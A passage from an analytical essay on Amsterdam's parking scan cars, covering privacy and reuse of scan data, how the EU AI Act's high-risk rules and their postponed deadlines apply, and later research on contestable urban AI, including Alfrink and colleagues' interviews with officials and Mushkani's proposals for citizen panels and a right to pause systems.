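Sawhney worries that police might obtain the parking data. He does not mention that, according to Alfrink and colleagues, the scan cars were already being used to look for stolen vehicles and vehicles sought by the police or prosecutors. If the register listed a scanned car as stolen, a national vehicle crime unit could act. The city also used the scans to study demand for parking, and it was exploring whether the cars could help tax outdoor advertising and spot rubbish left on the street.

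The city has apparently stopped using the scan cars to search for stolen vehicles. *Amsterdam Parking Inspectors Stop Using Scan Cars to Detect Stolen Vehicles*, from the news aggregator Lekker News, reports that the city concluded that using parking data this way broke privacy rules. The searches had led to the recovery of about 90 vehicles in 2021 and 2022. This is a weak source, but the current register entry is consistent with it. The entry no longer lists finding stolen vehicles among the cars' tasks, though it does list enforcing the ban on stopping on the pavement.

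Other municipalities have also found new tasks for their scan cars. Breda uses its cars to check on waste collection. Another municipality wanted to find broken street lights, which would have required cameras pointing upwards, possibly into people's flats. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that such additions may breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires an organisation to specify its purpose before it collects personal data. It wants a new risk assessment for every new task. Three of the nine municipalities had not supplied even the initial assessment that the GDPR normally requires before a municipality starts using scan cars.

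Sawhney's privacy concern is strongest where a city reuses scan-car data, because the evidence against ordinary parking checks is weaker. The cameras record more than parked cars, and drivers have to switch them on and off from the steering wheel to avoid filming oncoming traffic. But in 2018 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the city's use of scan cars did not violate the right to private life.

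### Which streets the cars visit

Neighbourhood profiling is the least certain of the three risks. Some municipalities use software to distribute the cars across districts, though enforcement staff always choose the exact route. Several send more cars to places where fewer people pay, such as busy shopping streets. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that relying on past data could lead to indirect discrimination, but it has no figures by neighbourhood and reports no proven case.

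If planners send cars wherever there were many fines in the past, they could create the self-reinforcing pattern that critics feared with PredPol in Los Angeles. The share of drivers who pay is a safer guide, because checking a street twice as often does not by itself lower that share. The authority mentions both measures. Suppliers told it that their software also guarantees every district a minimum number of checks, so that recent data exist for the whole city. Testing Sawhney's suspicion in Amsterdam would require the number of scans, fines and cancelled fines for each district, none of which appears in the register entry.

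### Is it a high-risk system?

Sawhney argues that because parking control poses these risks, it falls under the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The city's "low-risk" label is its own assessment, so it does not refute him. But under the Act, posing these risks is not enough to make a system high-risk.

The 2021 proposal defined high-risk systems by the risks they pose, but it used lists to decide which systems qualified. AI in certain regulated products could qualify, and any other system had to have a use listed in an annex, under headings such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, essential services and law enforcement. The Act adopted in 2024 keeps this structure but exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task.

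Reading number plates to check payment does not clearly match any item on either list. A plate is not a biometric feature, and a payment check is not a safety component of road traffic. The uses listed under essential services concern matters such as eligibility for benefits, and those under law enforcement concern criminal offences. The preambles to both texts also exclude AI used in tax authorities' administrative proceedings from high-risk law enforcement, and a Dutch parking fine is a tax assessment. This exclusion does not cover detecting cars stopped on the pavement, which Dutch law treats as a traffic offence, but that use would still have to match an item on the list.

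The Dutch authorities have not settled whether scan cars are high-risk. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that each type of scan-car use needs its own check against the annex. Elsewhere it gives the example of a system that becomes high-risk when its task changes from parking enforcement to criminal investigation with biometric identification. This suggests that it does not regard parking enforcement alone as high-risk.

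The interior minister, Heerma, was no more definite. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* (2026), he told parliament on 9 June that the duties depend on a system's risk class, but he did not give one for scan cars. He called their use a local matter and said he did not know which municipalities had them. His officials had advised this answer in a memo, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), writing that it was not for the cabinet to judge.

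Even if scan cars do qualify, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. From December 2027, public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems, as the Dutch local-government site Gemeente.nu explains in *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026). This is close to what Sawhney wanted for Amsterdam, but a city whose scan cars fall outside the high-risk list would not have to do it.

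For now, Amsterdam's binding duties come mainly from older law. The GDPR requires the city to assess privacy risks and limit how it reuses the data, and Dutch administrative law requires it to prepare each fine carefully and give sound reasons for it.

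## How later research has used the article

The study of Amsterdam's scan cars by Alfrink and colleagues is the only work confirmed to cite Sawhney's article. It does so in two consecutive sentences of its literature review, first listing the article among seven works on urban AI and then giving it as an example of research on automated parking control. The study does not describe Sawhney's argument, or adopt or dispute his framework.

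The search covered only the reference lists of a few works on urban AI, not a full citation index, so it cannot show how often researchers cite the article or how most of them use it. Three of the works searched do not cite it: *The urban right to AI* (2026), *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) and *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (2025). Rashid Mushkani of the Université de Montréal wrote all three, so they are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 102 citations for the special issue's editorial in May 2026, but researchers often cite an editorial to refer to a whole subject, so that count does not show how many used Sawhney's article.

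The dates also suggest that Sawhney had little influence on the one study that cites him. Alfrink and colleagues showed a draft of their main research material, a short video, to seven experts in February 2022 and began their interviews in May, before Sawhney's article came out in July. Their reference list also omits Mouffe, Lefebvre and Harvey. They seem to have come to the subject of dispute in a different way, which makes their findings a fairly independent check on his.

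### Designing for dispute

Alfrink and colleagues study contestable AI, meaning AI designed so that the people it affects can dispute its decisions and get it changed. Contestation in Sawhney's sense can take place entirely outside a system, in a campaign or a newspaper, whereas contestability has to be built into the system and the organisation that runs it. Alfrink and colleagues discuss the view that the people affected must be able to argue with whoever controls the system, and that also having a person check its output is not enough by itself. On that view, the employee who reviews Amsterdam's parking photographs does not make the system contestable, though the objection procedure might.

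Alfrink and colleagues also distinguish explanation, which describes how a system reached a result, from justification, which gives reasons for thinking the result is right. If a driver types one wrong letter into the parking app, the city can explain the fine by showing that the register held no payment for her plate. It still has to justify fining someone who paid. They found that Amsterdam offered explanations, for example in its algorithm register, but seemed less interested in justifications, or less aware that it needed them. Much of what Sawhney wants cities to disclose is also explanation.

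The researchers and a filmmaker made a video of just under two minutes to give officials something concrete to discuss. It shows an imaginary camera car that looks for rubbish, an idea taken from an Amsterdam pilot, and does not deal with parking. Software maps the rubbish and decides where to send collection trucks. But people feel watched and use the street less, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its predictions go out of date, so rubbish piles up where no truck comes.

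In the video, residents get an explanation, contact the city and discuss the problem with a city representative, and the two sides decide what to do. The city then writes the camera car's purpose on its bodywork, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images and updates the model with new data. The city improves the car after every dispute but never gives it up.

This reflects the researchers' view that contestability is about "leveraging conflict for continuous system improvement". Mouffe's adversaries may want something other than a better system. A more accurate camera would not help a resident who thinks the city should not film its streets, and the video offers that resident only a conversation. Sawhney's definition of contestation includes deliberating about alternatives, so it leaves more room for such an objection.

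### What the civil servants said

Alfrink and colleagues showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed each of them online, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. From the transcripts they drew 13 challenges, which they grouped under three themes:

| Theme | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Enabling residents to take part | Residents' knowledge and confidence; channels for reaching the city; getting feedback to developers; reporting inequality; limits of participation |
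| Connecting AI to democratic institutions | Control by elected politicians; outside oversight; ways to resolve disputes |
| Building the city's capacity | Divided departments; tools for accountability; officials' knowledge; contracts with suppliers; time and money |

Ten of the 17 officials worked in innovation and research, and only two in traffic, public space and parking. The researchers interviewed no residents, and the officials gave their first impressions of a video. The study is therefore good evidence of the obstacles officials expected, but does not show how residents fare when they dispute a system.

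Some of the interviews support Sawhney's admission that publishing data is not enough. One official recalled colleagues treating a score of 0.8 as 80% accuracy, when it measured how much the area the software marked overlapped with the real object. If people inside the city misread such figures, outsiders will too, as they did with the bike-share records in New York. Officials also said residents wrongly believed the parking cars recorded what passers-by looked like. Their suspicion had some basis, since the cameras do photograph the street, although the city blurs bystanders.

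Alfrink and colleagues expect better information to help residents who are already politically active but to do little to bring in others, many of whom do not believe they can influence the city. They did not test this judgement, but it weakens Sawhney's case for a digital right to information. Such a right could still be worth having, but it might mostly serve people who would have spoken up anyway.

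Sixteen of the 17 officials raised the question of democratic control. Several thought that using AI to carry out a policy was itself a political decision that the municipal council should debate. But elected politicians often know too little about the technology to debate it, and the developers who understand it are not accountable to voters. The city also has no routine for revising its systems when a new administration changes policy, so software can outlast the policy it was built to carry out.

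Contracts make this worse because a tender typically runs for three years, and the city may have to wait for the next one before it can impose a new requirement, such as greater transparency. The officials agreed with Sawhney that a city remains responsible when a supplier does the work, so in the meantime it is responsible for a system it cannot fully change.

Officials thought the existing procedures for complaints, objections and appeals should also work for decisions made with AI, but described these procedures as costly, stressful and heavily dependent on paper mail. "We criminalize the citizen very quickly," one said. The legal department phones people who have begun an appeal to hear them out, look for another solution and offer them the chance to withdraw. These calls could spare people unnecessary hearings, but could also lead them to drop justified complaints. The process for parking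 was comparatively good, because the objection website already showed owners the photographs in their case.

From these accounts, Alfrink and colleagues derived five ways for dispute to change a public system. Residents can

1. appeal against a decision about themselves;
2. take part in developing the system;
3. take part in making the policy behind it.

The other two use the accumulated record of appeals, from which developers can learn that the software needs changing, or politicians that the policy does. Amsterdam concentrated on the first two of the five, individual appeals and participation in development. This helps clarify what Sawhney is asking for. A driver who gets one fine cancelled has used a right of appeal, but Harvey's right to the city is a collective power to change the rules, and even many cancelled fines don't change the rules unless somebody acts on the pattern.

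### Who complains

Six of the officials mentioned "reporting inequality", the study's term for some residents being more able and more inclined than others to report a problem. Residents of Amsterdam's affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than those in disadvantaged ones, so the city serves them better than officials consider fair. The pilot that inspired the video was partly meant to correct this, because a camera car records rubbish whether or not anyone has reported it.

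Letting people dispute the car's decisions could bring back the old inequality, because confident residents would learn how to challenge the software's map and the trucks would return to their streets. Some officials were therefore wary of changing a system in direct response to individual reports. Others replied that a change prompted by one complaint can still be right if most residents benefit.

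The same thing could happen with parking. Suppose a city issues the same number of fines in two districts and wrongly fines 100 owners in each. In the first district 60 of those owners object, and in the second only 20 do. If the city upholds all the objections, 40 people in the first district and 80 in the second still pay money they do not owe. The city's records show three times as many errors in the first district, so an official who uses them to decide where to improve the system will start where the city has already corrected the most errors. Amsterdam's figures on objections cover the whole city, so they do not show whether this happens there.

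This is a serious difficulty for Sawhney, because he turned to contestation to help people whom consensus processes ignore. If the channels for dispute favour the same confident residents as the consultations did, contestation will reproduce the exclusion it was supposed to end. The city would also have a better excuse for that exclusion, because it could say that everyone had been free to object.

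The difficulty is greatest for individual complaints. An organisation such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition can raise a problem on behalf of people who would never fill in a form, and several of Sawhney's cases are disputes of this kind. But the officials said that Amsterdam's participation processes gave no one a way to represent an interest group. Participants spoke only for themselves, and those with technical or legal knowledge were likely to dominate.

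Many of the officials concluded that developers and civil servants should interpret and weigh what residents report. Someone has to do this, because only counting complaints would be unfair. But it leaves the final judgement to the people whose system is in dispute, who also recommended this arrangement. Studying appeals in bulk does not solve the problem either, because it also misses residents who never appeal. To learn about those residents, a city has to look for errors itself.

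### Two parallels from Montréal

Two of Mushkani's works address these difficulties. They share Sawhney's concerns but do not cite him, so they are not evidence of his influence. The most similar is the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI*, which, like Sawhney's article, draws on Lefebvre, Harvey and Mouffe and cites the position paper on Indigenous protocols. These shared sources are enough to explain the similarity.

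The thesis offers some evidence for a premise that Sawhney took from theory, Mouffe's claim that discussion does not resolve every conflict. In its studies, small groups of Montréal residents rated pictures of streets for qualities such as accessibility and inclusivity. Structured discussion brought them closer together on some criteria, but disagreements remained. However, the participants came through community partners, and Mushkani notes that agreement after a group discussion may reflect tiredness or compromise as well as persuasion.

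Mushkani proposes a standing panel of 12 to 18 people for each city, most selected to reflect its population. Members would receive pay, childcare and translation. The panel would address inequality in reporting better than an open complaints desk, because the city would seek people out. It could recommend pausing or ending a system, an outcome missing from the Amsterdam video. Mushkani acknowledges that organised interests could capture such a panel and that no city has tested the full scheme. The thesis leaves enforcement systems, which would include scan cars, to further rules that it does not supply.

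In *Right-to-Override*, Mushkani addresses who may stop a system, a question Sawhney's framework leaves open. Operators could pause an automated system for up to four hours, a municipal controller for 72 hours, and a civic board with community members for 30 days. Residents could request a pause but not order one. Each system would need a safe fallback prepared in advance, such as traffic lights that give pedestrians a turn in every cycle. In a simulation, this fallback cut the median pedestrian's wait from 90 to 56 seconds and added six seconds to the average driver's delay. The data were synthetic and the fallback was designed to help pedestrians, so the simulation mainly illustrates the trade-off.

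A pause would not have to wait for a complaint. Measurements could trigger one, including a comparison between a group at risk and everyone else:

disparity = (harm ÷ baseline for the group) ÷ (harm ÷ baseline for everyone else)

In an electricity shortage, the harm is the power a group goes without and the baseline is its normal demand. Mushkani suggests 1.2 as an illustrative limit, meaning the group suffers 20% more harm in proportion to its baseline, and leaves each city to set its own limit.

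The measure is accurate only if the harm is counted accurately. In the parking example above, with wrongful fines as the harm and all fines as the baseline, the true disparity between the districts is 1. If the city counts only successful objections, the figure for the quieter district is 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33, and its residents' fines appear to be wrongful only a third as often as their neighbours'.
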